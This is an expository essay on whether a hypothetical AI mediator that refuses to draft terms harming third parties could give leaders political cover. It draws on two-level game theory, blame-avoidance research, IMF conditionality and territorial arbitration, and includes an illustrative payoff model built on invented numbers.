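# Political cover from an AI mediator that refuses to harm outsiders

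## What is political cover, and how could a mediator's limits provide it?

Political cover is a reduction in the punishment a leader suffers for a choice, at home or from allies, because an outside body appears responsible for it or vouches for it. A finance minister who cuts pensions and points to a lender's conditions is looking for cover, as is a president who gives up a disputed island and points to an arbitrator's ruling. Political scientists have studied cover mainly where the outside body is a court, a lender, an international organisation or a human envoy. An AI system that helps two rival states negotiate, but refuses to help them harm anyone outside the talks, could be a new source of cover, though this is still hypothetical. The refusal might frustrate the leaders, but it could also let them reject a demand from their own side that they would be punished heavily for rejecting alone.

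### A border, a river and a third state

Suppose states A and B have disputed a strip of land on their border for decades and are now negotiating a settlement with the help of an AI mediator. A river flows through the strip into a third state, C, which is not part of the talks. A's hardliners (domestic groups that demand tougher terms than the leader wants) insist on a clause that would let A divert the river and cut off C's water. A's main ally, which has its own dispute with C, wants the same clause.

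A's leader dislikes the clause, perhaps because she thinks it cruel or fears a war with C. But the hardliners can bring down her government and the ally can stop its aid, so it would be risky for her to refuse outright. She asks the mediator to draft the clause, and it declines because its rules forbid it to draft, propose or help carry out terms that harm outsiders, meaning people or states that an agreement affects but that have no seat in the talks. She then tells her coalition that she cannot get the clause.

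A mediator with such a rule is a restricted mediator, and one that would help with any terms the two parties want is an unrestricted mediator. Both kinds only help the parties towards an agreement, which the parties remain free to reject. In adjudication, by contrast, a court or arbitrator gives a ruling that the parties have agreed to treat as binding. This difference matters for cover because a court can forbid the diversion of the river, while a mediator can only withhold its help. A and B could still write the clause themselves, as A's hardliners could easily point out to their leader.

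No government has, on the public record, handed a negotiation between states to an AI system that drafts the agreement and stops when it meets a forbidden clause. People who work on the subject mostly discuss much smaller roles for AI. *AI and the Future of Mediation* (Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, 2026) draws on a workshop of more than 45 mediators and technology experts, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, held with the Doha Forum. It sees uses for AI in gathering scattered information, translating, exploring scenarios and monitoring agreements. It also reports worries about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation, and recommends starting with a narrow pilot tool that simulates scenarios while people keep making the political judgements. A wider CSIS research programme, *AI and the Future of Conflict*, adds mapping stakeholders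 and tracking proposals from draft to draft. An Oxford report, *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), likewise treats AI as an aid to conflict resolution led by humans. With no public case of an AI mediator of this kind to study, the evidence on political cover comes from older institutions, and any lesson for AI is an analogy.

### Bargaining at two tables

A's leader has the formal power to say no to her hardliners, but she may still want help because she depends on support at home. Political scientists usually think about her position as a two-level game, which Robert Putnam described in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). A leader bargains with foreign counterparts and, at the same time, with party figures, legislators, agencies and interest groups at home, and each bargain limits the other. A move that makes sense in one can ruin her in the other, and she cannot make different moves in each,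 because the territory either changes hands or it does not. Putnam drew the idea from the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where foreign demands helped some leaders adopt policies that they privately favoured.

Ratification links the tables. Putnam uses the term for any formal or informal domestic approval that an agreement needs to take effect, which includes both a vote of the United States Senate and the willingness of trade unions to go along with an austerity programme. Ratification is not limited to democracies. Putnam notes that in 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. He also allows for several layers of approval, and the consent of A's ally can reasonably be counted as one of them if the settlement cannot work without the ally's money or troops.

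A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that its domestic groups would approve. Two states can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap. In this example, the disputed strip is 100 kilometres long, and the only question for now is how many kilometres go to A. B's domestic groups would approve any settlement giving A 60 kilometres or fewer. The minimum that A's groups would approve varies from row to row below. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows Putnam's.

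```
Km to A:        0    10   20   30   40   50   60   70   80   90   100
B, maximum 60   ===============================
A, minimum 40                       ===============================
A, minimum 50                            ==========================
A, minimum 70                                      ================
```

With A's minimum at 40, any split between 40 and 60 would pass in both countries. If opinion in A hardens and the minimum rises to 50, the range shrinks to between 50 and 60, leaving only the deals that are better for A. If the minimum rises to 70, no split would pass in both. Putnam's real example of this last case is the talks between Britain and Argentina before the Falklands war. One side or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and it became clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

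People at home who would lose little if the talks failed will approve fewer agreements, so their country's win-set is smaller. Putnam also points out that ratification compares an agreement only with no agreement, since neither side can amend the text without reopening the talks abroad. This matters for the water clause, which is a separate term and not a point on the line. As long as the clause is on offer, A's hardliners can hold out for a settlement that contains it. If the clause is really unavailable, they must choose between a settlement without it and no settlement. Some will accept the settlement. Others, who lose little from another decade of border dispute, will prefer no settlement. Whether the leader benefits then depends on how much she values each outcome.

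Putnam first treated the leader as a mere agent of her constituents, then dropped that assumption. A leader has views of her own and in effect a veto, because a deal she opposes is unlikely to be struck even if her country would ratify it. His example is Woodrow Wilson in 1919. By Putnam's account, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and the other main signatories could accept those reservations, but Wilson refused. So A's leader can already block the water clause. Her difficulty is the political damage she would suffer for blocking it, and cover helps her only so far as it reduces that damage.

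### How having less freedom can help a negotiator

A limit on one's choices is often an asset in bargaining, or as the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) put it in *An Essay on Bargaining*, "weakness is often strength". He was writing about bargains in which a range of outcomes would be better for both sides than no deal, but more for one side means less for the other. Within that range, each side gives way only if it thinks the other will not, so a party that has visibly lost the ability to give way has an advantage.

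His main illustration is the sale of a house. The seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and so has no reason to believe the buyer's vow not to pay more than $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

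Governments do something similar when an executive negotiates under a law that the legislature will not meet in time to change. Putnam's example is the Panama Canal negotiations, in which the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least sixty-seven senators.

Schelling noted that a commitment works only if the other side sees it and believes it, and that two sides tied to incompatible positions will deadlock. He also noticed a weakness that matters for the AI case. The seller of the house can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from his bet. The bet holds only if the third party is hard to reach or has no interest in being paid off, and Schelling imagined institutions whose business would rest on a reputation for never renegotiating. An AI mediator would resemble such an institution if its developer never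 changed the rule about outsiders for a single negotiation. If A's hardliners suspect that their leader could get the rule waived with a phone call, her report that she couldn't get the clause will sound like an excuse.

### Leverage and cover

The buyer in Schelling's story uses his limit against the seller, and the Secretary of State used the Senate against Panama. Both negotiators used a limit as leverage, to get more from the other side. To get cover, A's leader takes a limit from the negotiation abroad and uses it against people at home and against an ally that sees itself as on her side. The same constraint can in principle provide both leverage and cover, and writers on two-level games often discuss them together, but they have different consequences when the constraint applies to both states.

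A rule against harming outsiders applies to A and B in the same words. It doesn't specify how they should divide the 100 kilometres, and neither can cite it to claim ten more, so it gives neither state an obvious bargaining advantage. But a rule with equal wording can have unequal effects. In the example, only A's coalition wants to divert the river, so only A loses an option it cared about. B may also lose something if A would have given it a few kilometres of land in exchange for its consent to the diversion.

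Both leaders can use the mediator's rule as cover without taking anything from each other, whereas territory gained by one side is lost by the other. A's leader can use the rule to resist the water clause, and B's leader can use it to resist his own hardliners, who might want to push a refugee population over the border into a fourth state. Each may even welcome the other's cover. Putnam distinguishes a state that chooses to break its word from one that fails to deliver because approval at home falls through. He calls the second case involuntary defection, and observes that negotiators often help each other get the final deal ratified because of this risk. If the mediator's refusal makes it easier for A's leader to keep her government together without the water clause, B has a more reliable partner.

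Political cover may weaken a leader's bargaining position. Putnam notes that a negotiator facing hardliners at home can use the implied threat from them to win more abroad. A leader who has used the mediator to talk hardliners down has a weaker threat to use when the talks return to land. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, but it would presumably be small if the hardliners gave up only the water clause and stayed as stubborn as before about land.

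### Taking the blame and changing minds

An outside body can reduce a leader's punishment for an unpopular choice in two ways. It can take the blame while people still dislike the choice, or its judgement can persuade them that the choice was right.

Putnam's example of the blame route is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions. He says many stabilisation programmes are "misleadingly" said to be imposed by the IMF, when people inside the government wanted them all along. In Italy's negotiations of 1974 and 1977, he writes, domestic conservatives exploited IMF pressure to get measures they could not have passed otherwise. This could work without anyone in Italy thinking the measures wise, as long as they seemed unavoidable.

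Persuasion works by changing what people think of a policy's merits. When people are unsure which policy is best, a message from abroad can win over the undecided and encourage a minority that already agreed, which Putnam calls suasive reverberation. He quotes a late German convert to economic stimulus in the 1970s, who explained that in the end "even" the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, had supported the idea. The endorsement carried weight because the Bank was such an unlikely supporter.

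A mediator designed to strengthen one of these routes may tend to weaken the other, though this is an inference from Putnam and Schelling, neither of whom had machines in mind. A rigid rule best helps A's leader shift the blame, because the more mechanical the refusal, the clearer it is that no argument of hers could have changed it. But if the mediator refuses every clause of a certain type, A's public learns little when it refuses this one. They learn that cutting off C's water counts as harm to outsiders, which most of them already knew. They would learn more if the hardliners had been claiming that C had plenty of other water, since the refusal would contradict that factual claim. They would also learn more from a mediator that used discretion and gave reasons, but the leader might have been able to persuade such a mediator, so her hardliners will say that she should have tried harder.

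Both routes can also fail together. Putnam warns that foreign pressure sometimes produces a backlash, which is more likely when people at home regard its source as an adversary. He thinks persuasion is more common between countries with close relations, and probably more common in economic negotiations than in political and military ones. A border settlement between rivals has neither advantage, so persuasion is less likely there. It would be even less likely if a company in B, or in a country friendly to B, had built the mediator.

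### Avoiding blame for a concession, and for a refusal

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. He called this negativity bias. From it he derived a set of strategies for avoiding blame, including scapegoating and passing the buck. Both are forms of blame-shifting, or presenting an unpopular decision as someone else's. He also concluded that politicians will sometimes give up discretion even when keeping it would offer them good chances to claim credit.

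By agreeing in advance to a restricted mediator, A's leader would surrender discretion in this way. She would give up some freedom to shape the treaty, and in return she would no longer be the only person to blame over a certain class of demands. Whether she would be better off is less certain than Weaver suggests. In survey experiments on crises, Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that elected executives who accepted blame kept more public support than those who deflected it.

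Most research on political cover is about concessions. A leader gives land, money or market access to a foreign government or a creditor, and an outside body helps her survive the anger at home. A's leader instead wants cover for refusing her own side's demand to harm someone outside the negotiation. The psychology may well be similar, but there are several reasons to adjust the findings before applying them to her case.

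One difference is who benefits. When a leader concedes territory to B, the enemy gains, and her hardliners can call her a traitor. When she declines to cut off C's water, a bystander gains, and the charge is less convincing unless C is disliked as much as B. Weaver's negativity bias also suggests that people may be less angry about a refused clause, which withholds something they never had, than about a concession, which takes away something they have. There may therefore be less anger for cover to reduce. Hardliners understand this too, and can be expected to talk about the river as if it had always been theirs.

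The people the clause would harm do not vote in A, so they cannot remove the leader from office if she accepts it. If she refuses, she disappoints her own supporters, who can vote her out. Apart from any sympathy for C inside A, almost all the domestic blame therefore comes from refusing. A leader who thinks the clause is wrong may still accept it to avoid that blame, and cover could matter more to her than to a leader whose refusal would please some voters at home while angering others.

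The two kinds of cover also affect the win-set differently. Cover for a concession enlarges it, because people approve an agreement they would otherwise have rejected. Cover for a refusal accompanies the removal of a term that some groups required for their approval, so the win-set may shrink. Research on concessions can therefore show whether an outside body changes whom people blame, but not whether A's hardliners will still ratify a settlement with B after the water clause is removed.

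## When does a leader gain from a mediator's refusal?

A's leader can blame the mediator when the water clause fails, but she must agree to a restricted mediator before the talks begin. Her hardliners may resent that, and some of them will blame her for the missing clause anyway. Whether she gains depends mainly on how much she dislikes the clause, how badly her own side would punish her for refusing it, and how much of that punishment the mediator would deflect. The comparison below illustrates how these factors combine. It uses numbers invented for this reference, in arbitrary units, and no one has estimated such values for a real leader.

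### A payoff comparison for one leader

Suppose that A's hardliners are certain to demand the water clause, that B would agree to it, and that the settlement takes effect whether or not it contains the clause. Five quantities then matter:

- M is the value of the settlement to A's leader.
- w is the value of the clause to her personally, before any punishment. It is negative if she dislikes the clause.
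- p is the punishment she suffers if she refuses the demand alone.
- s is the share of p that moves to the mediator if the mediator refuses.
- k is the cost of choosing a restricted mediator at the outset, for example because opponents accuse her of handing foreign policy to a machine.

With an unrestricted mediator, the leader can include the clause and get M + w or refuse it and get M − p, and she chooses whichever is better. With a restricted mediator, the clause is unavailable. She bears the part of the punishment that does not shift away from her, and she has already incurred k.

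```
Unrestricted mediator:   M + (the larger of w and -p)
Restricted mediator:     M - (1 - s)p - k
```

M appears in both lines and cancels out, so the leader prefers the restricted mediator when (1 − s)p + k, the remaining blame plus her loss from choosing the mediator, is smaller than both p and −w. If this sum were larger than p, she would do better to refuse the clause on her own. If it were larger than −w, which measures her dislike of the clause, she would do better to accept the clause.

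Let M = 10, p = 10, s = 0.6 and k = 1. Under the restricted mediator, the leader suffers 4 of the 10 units of punishment and loses 1 for her choice, so she ends with 5 whatever she thinks of the clause. Under the unrestricted mediator, her result depends on w.

| Value of the clause to the leader (w) | Her decision with an unrestricted mediator | Unrestricted payoff | Restricted payoff | Preferred mediator |
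|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | Refuses the clause | 0 | 5 | Restricted |
| −7 | Accepts the clause | 3 | 5 | Restricted |
| −3 | Accepts the clause | 7 | 5 | Unrestricted |
| 4 | Accepts the clause | 14 | 5 | Unrestricted |

Only the first two leaders prefer restriction, and the difference between them matters to C. The leader at −12 finds the clause so repugnant that she would refuse it and take the full punishment even without the mediator's rule. The rule spares her 5 units of trouble, but C keeps its water either way. The clause hurts the leader at −7 less than her hardliners could, so she would give in without the rule, and C keeps its water because of it.

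The leader at −3 also dislikes the clause, but not enough to accept a loss of 5 to remove it, and the leader at 4 wants it. Cover therefore gives neither of them a reason to choose a restricted mediator. B might insist on one, but that possibility belongs to the two-leader case. A more valuable settlement does not make the restricted mediator more attractive to a leader, since M cancels out as long as she can get the settlement with either mediator.

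Assuming that the demand is certain makes the restricted mediator look better than it is, because the leader loses k at the outset and her hardliners may never ask for the clause. If they do ask, the mediator saves the −7 leader 3 units, since she loses 4 in blame instead of the 7 she would have lost by giving in. If k is 1, she should choose the restricted mediator only if she thinks the chance of the demand is greater than one in three. The −12 leader saves 6, so for her the chance need only be greater than one in six.

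The rule also applies to every clause that harms outsiders, including any the leader wants. Suppose the −7 leader's hardliners also want to close a lake to C's fishing boats, which is worth 4 to her, and that she would suffer another 10 units of punishment for refusing this clause alone. With an unrestricted mediator, she accepts both clauses and gets 10 − 7 + 4, or 7. With a restricted one, she suffers 4 units of blame for each missing clause and loses another 1, which leaves her with 1. She now prefers the unrestricted mediator, although her view of the river hasn't changed. IMF borrowers have a similar concern about how far outside limits extend. In a book on IMF programmes, the political scientist James Vreeland argues that governments have an ideal level of conditions they want the Fund to impose, and that Tanzania in 1976 wanted a loan with only weak ones. But borrowers can negotiate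 their conditions, unlike a leader facing a fixed rule about outsiders.

### How much blame has to move

If s falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the leader suffers 8 of the 10 units of punishment herself and gets only 1 with the restricted mediator. The −12 leader still prefers it, because refusing alone would leave her with 0. The −7 leader doesn't, because she can get 3 by giving in. The −12 leader is the only one of the four in the table who prefers the restricted mediator when cover is this weak, and she would have spared C without it.

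This result is nearly general. The mediator changes the outcome for C only when the leader would otherwise have accepted the clause but prefers to be without it. Her dislike of the clause must then lie between (1 − s)p + k and p. This range runs from 5 to 10 when s is 0.6, and from 9 to 10 when s is 0.2. Its width is sp − k, the blame that shifts minus the cost of choosing the mediator. As the width approaches zero, the only leaders who still gain from the mediator are those who would have refused the clause anyway. So even if leaders willingly adopted restricted mediators, that alone would not show that the mediators protected anyone.

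The comparison also gives the minimum share of blame that has to move. With p at 10 and k at 1, the −12 leader needs s to be above 0.1, the −7 leader needs it above 0.4, and the −3 leader needs it above 0.8. Experiments on blame, covered in their own section, give some idea of which values are realistic. People commonly expect governments to use the IMF as a scapegoat, but even in this case, according to *The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited*, little is known about how governments shape whom citizens hold responsible for the Fund's programmes.

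Cover is worth more as the hardliners become fiercer, but only up to a point. If s is again 0.6 and p rises from 10 to 20, the −7 leader suffers 8 units of blame even with the mediator's help. Restriction then leaves her with 1, while giving in still leaves her with 3. She switches to giving in when p passes 15. If p is below 7, she refuses the clause without anyone's help. The mediator therefore protects C from this leader only when p is between 7 and 15. If fiercer hardliners were also harder to persuade that the mediator was responsible, s would fall as p rose and this range would be narrower.

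### Hardliners who can punish and hardliners who can block

So far, A's hardliners could punish the leader by denouncing her, deserting her at the next election or making trouble for her in parliament, but they could not block the settlement. Suppose instead that they control enough votes to veto any settlement without the water clause. If the mediator refuses to include the clause, there is no deal, which is worth about 0 to the leader.

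The −7 leader gets 3 from a settlement that includes the clause, so she prefers the unrestricted mediator. With the restricted one, she would get no deal and lose k. The −12 leader would get −2 from a settlement with the clause, so she would not sign it and gets no deal under either mediator. Cover might reduce the blame for the failed talks, but it can't restore the settlement.

A mediator's refusal can change whom people are angry with, which helps a leader whose hardliners can only express anger. If they hold a veto, she needs their votes for the settlement, and they can fully believe her excuse and still reject it. The numbers above are based on the assumption that they would vote against the settlement. But if they would lose a lot from failed talks, their threat of a veto may be partly a bluff, which the mediator's refusal would help to expose.

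Vreeland (2004), in *Institutional Determinants of IMF Agreements*, explains how an executive can use the IMF to put pressure on veto players, the actors whose consent a policy change needs. The finance minister sends the Fund a letter of intent, which the legislature does not have to approve. Once the Fund's board accepts it, anyone who blocks the promised reforms is also rejecting the IMF. The Fund may then restrict loans, creditors may refuse to reschedule debts, and investors may stay away. The blockers also hold office and have to face voters in a bad economy, so some of them would rather accept the reform. President Cardoso of Brazil, for example, had tried for years to get certain measures past resistance in his own coalition. At the end of 1998, after the East Asian financial crisis, he entered an IMF arrangement and presented the measures as necessary to win the Fund's approval.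 The resisters then accepted some of these measures.

A restricted mediator has little of this power. It lends no money, and its refusal removes the clause without making failed talks any worse for A's hardliners. An executive can also commit the country to an IMF programme before the blockers have a say, whereas a peace settlement usually needs their approval at the end. The analogy would be closer if outside donors promised to pay for border reconstruction only after a settlement without harmful clauses, because the hardliners would then lose money by blocking it. But the pressure would come from the donors, who could apply it without an AI mediator.

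A's leader can also deal with blockers through what Putnam calls side-payments, inducements offered to marginal supporters. He notes that the Carter White House offered public works projects, among other things, to win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal treaty. The leader needs to win only enough votes to ratify the settlement. Some heads of hardline groups may also want cover of their own. Putnam cites the economist Luigi Spaventa's argument that Italy's trade unions and Communists in the 1970s favoured austerity but found the IMF's demands helpful in dealing with their own members. The chief of a hardline party in A who had privately tired of the water clause could use the mediator's refusal in the same way. Such cases would make cover more useful against blockers than one would judge from the numbers, though they depend on a split between the party's leaders and its followers.

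A group that can only punish a leader may later gain the power to block a deal. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models a foreign power that offers a country's leader a deal in return for concessions, followed by an election between a dovish leader and a hawkish one. The terms of the deal affect how voters judge the leader, and so who governs next. Its example is Iran, where the nuclear negotiations and the later American withdrawal from the agreement emboldened hardliners, and voters in 2021 elected Ebrahim Raisi, who insisted on greater sanctions relief as a condition for reviving the deal. *Re-election and Renegotiation* also models agreements that a government makes before an election, which become the starting point if a new government renegotiates. The threat of replacement can make a deal more likely in some conditions and wreck it in others.

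These models concern concessions to a foreign government. A's leader faces a different choice over the river, but the same sequence could apply to her. She could use the mediator's refusal to get a settlement ratified without the water clause, keep 4 units of blame, and lose the next election partly because of that blame. Her successor, who campaigned on the river, could then reopen the settlement. C would be protected only as long as the leader's cover kept her, or someone like her, in office.

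### What formal models of domestic limits add

Political scientists have built many formal models of two-level games, mostly to test the Schelling conjecture, the claim that a hawkish constituency at home helps a negotiator abroad. Because these models deal with leverage rather than political cover, researchers can use them to check some of the assumptions behind the payoff comparison, such as that limits can help and that hardliners are predictable, but not to test its result.

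On the first assumption they mostly agree that a limit can help, within bounds. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, first consider a government that does not face an election. The executive can then use a hawkish legislature to get more from the foreign country only if the legislature is not too hawkish. When there is an election and the executive has to guess what the legislature will want, greater divisions in government make ratification more likely to fail and reduce the executive's influence over the foreign country. In the payoff comparison, too, moderately fierce hardliners make cover useful and very fierce or blocking ones make it useless, although the mechanism is different.

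Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, adds that the value of a domestic limit depends on whom the executive answers to. In his model, an executive with a national constituency, such as a nationally elected president, benefits from the limit. The comparison accounts for this only through w and p. A president who answers to the whole country may find the water clause distasteful and have other voters to fall back on, while a prime minister whose seat depends on the border districts may face a much larger p for the same refusal. In the model in Liu (2022), *Domestic constraints in crisis bargaining*, leaders' payoffs from war and peace differ from their countries' because of political bias and audience costs (the support a leader loses for backing down or making a concession in public). That supports defining w as the clause's value to the leader herself,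 since a clause could be good for A and still be worth −7 to her.

The models differ most from the comparison in what the leader knows. In the comparison, she knows the exact values of p and s and whether the hardliners will punish or block. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida, 1993) shows that when negotiators know their own domestic politics and are uncertain only about the other country, domestic limits may or may not improve their bargaining position, but do not make ratification difficult. When information about domestic politics is incomplete, ratification can fail, although the negotiators may still expect to do better on average than without the limits.

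Suppose the −7 leader is unsure whether her hardliners will veto a settlement without the clause or only punish it. If they only punish it, the settlement less the remaining blame is worth 6 to her, and if they veto it she gets nothing. In both cases we subtract k, which is 1 here. When the chance of a veto is one in five, the restricted mediator is worth 0.8 × 6 − 1, or 3.8, which is better than the 3 she gets by giving in. When the chance is one in two, it is worth only 2. She should switch to the unrestricted mediator once she thinks the chance of a veto is above one in three, so a leader who is unsure of her own parliament may turn down cover that would have worked.

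She could try to find out by asking, but her hardliners have reasons to mislead her. Iida (1996) finds that taking polls before a negotiation can lead domestic groups to vote strategically and so tighten the limits on the negotiator. A's hardliners would probably tell any pollster that they would never ratify a settlement without the river.

They may also vote strategically on the settlement itself. Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that in most earlier models, the people who ratify a deal treat each offer as if it were the last. In his model, two negotiators take turns making offers, and a ratifier who rejects a deal sends them back for another round while the status quo continues. He concentrates on the case in which the ratifier prefers every possible deal to the status quo, where earlier models imply that the need for ratification makes no difference. He finds that it still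 helps the negotiators against each other, except in extreme cases in which they are very impatient and what they are bargaining over is hard to divide.

Applied to A, this weakens the point that hardliners who would lose from failed talks are bluffing when they threaten a veto. They could vote down the first settlement without the clause and wait for a better one. Waiting makes sense only if they expect something to change. A mediator that never relaxed its rule would remove one such hope, but they could still hope for a different leader or mediator. Humphreys also discusses a 1997 model by Hayes and Smith in which voters cannot reject a deal but can replace the negotiator with someone who will revise it. In that model, a strong domestic rival can hurt the negotiator without affecting how she bargains. Likewise, A's leader might use the mediator skilfully and still lose votes to a rival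 who promised to do without it.

Nearly all of this concerns one leader at a time. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models negotiators who both face constraints at home. If one faces a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one. Incomplete information can reverse these results. Whether A and B would both accept the same restricted mediator depends on more than each leader's separate payoff.

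### Why a leader may hide her wish for a limit

The payoff comparison treats s and k as fixed, but the leader's own conduct can change both. Suppose A's leader announces that she is delighted with the mediator's rule because it will protect the country from cruel demands. Her hardliners will conclude that she chose the mediator to frustrate them. They will punish her for the choice, which raises k, and blame her when the clause fails, which lowers s. If k rises from 1 to 2 and s falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the restricted mediator is worth only 1 to her. The −12 leader would still choose it, but the −7 leader would go back to the unrestricted mediator and accept the clause.

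Choosing a restricted mediator can raise suspicion about the leader's views, even if she keeps quiet. With the original numbers, only leaders who dislike the clause by more than 5 gain from a restricted mediator. A hardliner who understood this and saw her choose one freely could work out roughly how she felt about the river. He would learn nothing more from the later refusal, because the mediator would refuse the clause for any leader.

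Economists and political scientists have modelled a related problem in domestic politics. In *Delegation and accountability*, Fox and Jordan study legislators who can decide a policy themselves or leave it to an expert bureaucrat, and who must weigh the electoral effects of delegating as well as the resulting policy. They identify conditions in which delegation gives politicians some plausible deniability. Strayhorn (2019), in *Plausible deniability*, considers corruption that a politician can commit directly or through an agent. Some agents also misbehave on their own account, so a voter who discovers the corruption can't be sure that the politician was behind it. Sparing a neighbour's water is very different from corruption, but A's leader relies on the same doubt for protection. Her hardliners must think that she might have ended up with this mediator even if she had wanted the clause.

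That is easier to believe when the leader had other reasons to choose the mediator. It might be much better than its rivals at drafting border agreements, or most states might already use it. Vreeland describes something similar to k, which he calls "sovereignty costs", when governments go to the IMF and their opponents accuse them of selling out the country. He suggests that executives are more likely to sign after an election, when the agreement is less of a campaign issue, and when they can point to other developing countries or earlier governments of their own that did the same. By this reasoning, k would be highest for the first leader to accept a restricted mediator and lower for later ones.

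A leader who wants the limit may be safest complaining about it. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus that other governments had demanded. Putnam reports that Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and that only his closest advisers suspected he had "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. Most of the American officials involved did not understand his domestic strategy. Meanwhile, American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder to reduce its own oil imports. Even insiders disagreed about how much the foreign pressure had mattered. In Japan, which also promised faster growth at Bonn, a finance ministry official attributed the promise 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics, while a trade ministry official guessed it was half and half.

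Nigeria's public position contradicted its private one more plainly in its 1983 talks with the IMF. President Shehu Shagari declared that "Nigeria will not be dictated to", while officials in his administration admitted privately that they wanted the Fund involved to get "alibis" for persuading the politicians. By Vreeland's account, the two sides never reached an agreement, because the IMF demanded more than Shagari could deliver with a hostile legislature and an election approaching. A military regime soon replaced him and, without the Fund, decreed most of the reforms he had wanted. It had much less need of an alibi because it didn't have to persuade a legislature or face an election.

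Both cases are about economic policy, and in both the leader wanted cover for doing something unpopular. A leader who wanted cover for leaving a clause out of a peace settlement would have the same reason to hide her satisfaction, so an observer could learn very little from her public statements. If A's leader denounced the mediator's rule, she might be the leader at 4, who wanted the clause, or the leader at −7, who was relieved to lose it. Schelling saw the same difficulty in bargaining generally, and thought that an observer can seldom tell a deliberate tactic from an intuitive or accidental one. What officials say in private is better evidence, though it often comes out years later and from people with reputations to protect. The best evidence is a choice that is hard to explain unless the government wanted the limit, such as Uruguay's decision in 1990 to enter an IMF programme when,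 according to Vreeland, it did not need the loan.

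## Do leaders turn to mediators, courts and lenders for cover?

Leaders who want cover have reason to hide it, so researchers look for evidence in insiders' accounts and in large datasets that show which governments tend to go to an outside body. The best-known insider account is Putnam's history of the 1978 Bonn summit.

### The Bonn summit

In the late 1970s, the Carter administration and many weaker countries wanted the three "locomotive" economies, the United States, West Germany and Japan, to stimulate demand and pull the rest of the West out of the slump that followed the first oil shock. The Germans and Japanese protested that careful managers shouldn't have to bail out spendthrifts. Chancellor Schmidt also complained about America's appetite for imported oil. The leaders made a trade at Bonn. Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Carter promised to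 free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Prime Minister Fukuda of Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. According to Putnam, the governments carried out almost all of this.

Schmidt "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. Officials in his office and the Economics Ministry, as well as people in his party and the trade unions, had also argued privately in early 1978 that Germany needed a stimulus for its own sake, particularly with elections coming in 1980. They had little hope of getting it past the Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats in the governing coalition, the banks and the leadership of the central bank. Japan had a similar split, with the trade ministry and some business interests on one side and the Finance Ministry on the other. In Washington, key economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy, while the president's closest political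 aides opposed it.

Putnam concludes that the foreign pressure was necessary, because the faction that wanted the change was outnumbered in each country. But he also thinks the pressure would have failed without those factions. If the same holds for A, the mediator's refusal will probably help A's leader only when others in her government or coalition already want to spare C, or at least care more about the settlement than about the river. She would need them to repeat that the clause is unavailable and argue for signing anyway.

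Besides an excuse, the summit gave Schmidt a trade he could defend at home. Germany would stimulate its economy in exchange for American action on oil, which Germans wanted, whereas A gets nothing in exchange when the mediator refuses the water clause. So we can't tell from Bonn how far Schmidt would have got with cover alone. Putnam admits it is hard to know what the three governments would have done without the summit, although he thinks they would very probably not have adopted the same policies on the same scale.

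The American case is even harder to read as a search for cover. Congress had blocked the decontrol of oil prices under Nixon, Ford and Carter. In April 1979, Carter decided to decontrol them gradually by administrative action, on a schedule that delayed the full increase until after the 1980 election. Supporters and opponents of decontrol agree that the Bonn pledge was central to the administration's internal debate that winter, so it did help one group of officials against another. But Putnam notes that Carter may not have fully understood the pledge's domestic consequences when he made it. If so, he is unlikely to have made it for cover, even though his officials later used it that way.

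### Which governments take territorial disputes to court

The largest body of evidence is on territory. In *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, Allee and Huth (2006) consider a leader who expects to have to give up land. His opponents at home will say he gave it away if he concedes it in direct talks, but if a court or arbitrator awards it to the other side, he can say he is complying with a ruling. Allee and Huth therefore predict that leaders will choose legal settlement over direct talks more often when they expect heavy punishment for a voluntary concession.

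Allee and Huth tested this on nearly 1,500 rounds of talks about disputed territory. They found that leaders chose the legal route when they were highly accountable to political opposition at home, and also when the dispute mattered a lot to people at home. In the payoff comparison, these leaders have a large p, the punishment for acting alone. In a companion article, *The Pursuit of Legal Settlements to Territorial Disputes* (2006), they compared the cover explanation with a realist one and with the idea that clear law gives both sides an obvious settlement to agree on. They found considerable support for the cover explanation. Simmons had already found in *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance* (2002) that governments whose domestic politics kept them from negotiating concessions were more likely to commit to arbitration.

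These results matter because a leader who goes to court gives up control of the outcome and may lose land that she could have kept by stalling. With a restricted mediator, she gives up much less, only its help with one class of clause. If leaders accept the larger sacrifice partly for cover, some might accept the smaller one. The comparison with A's leader is only approximate, because the leaders in these studies wanted help conceding something to a rival, and the body they chose could issue a binding ruling.

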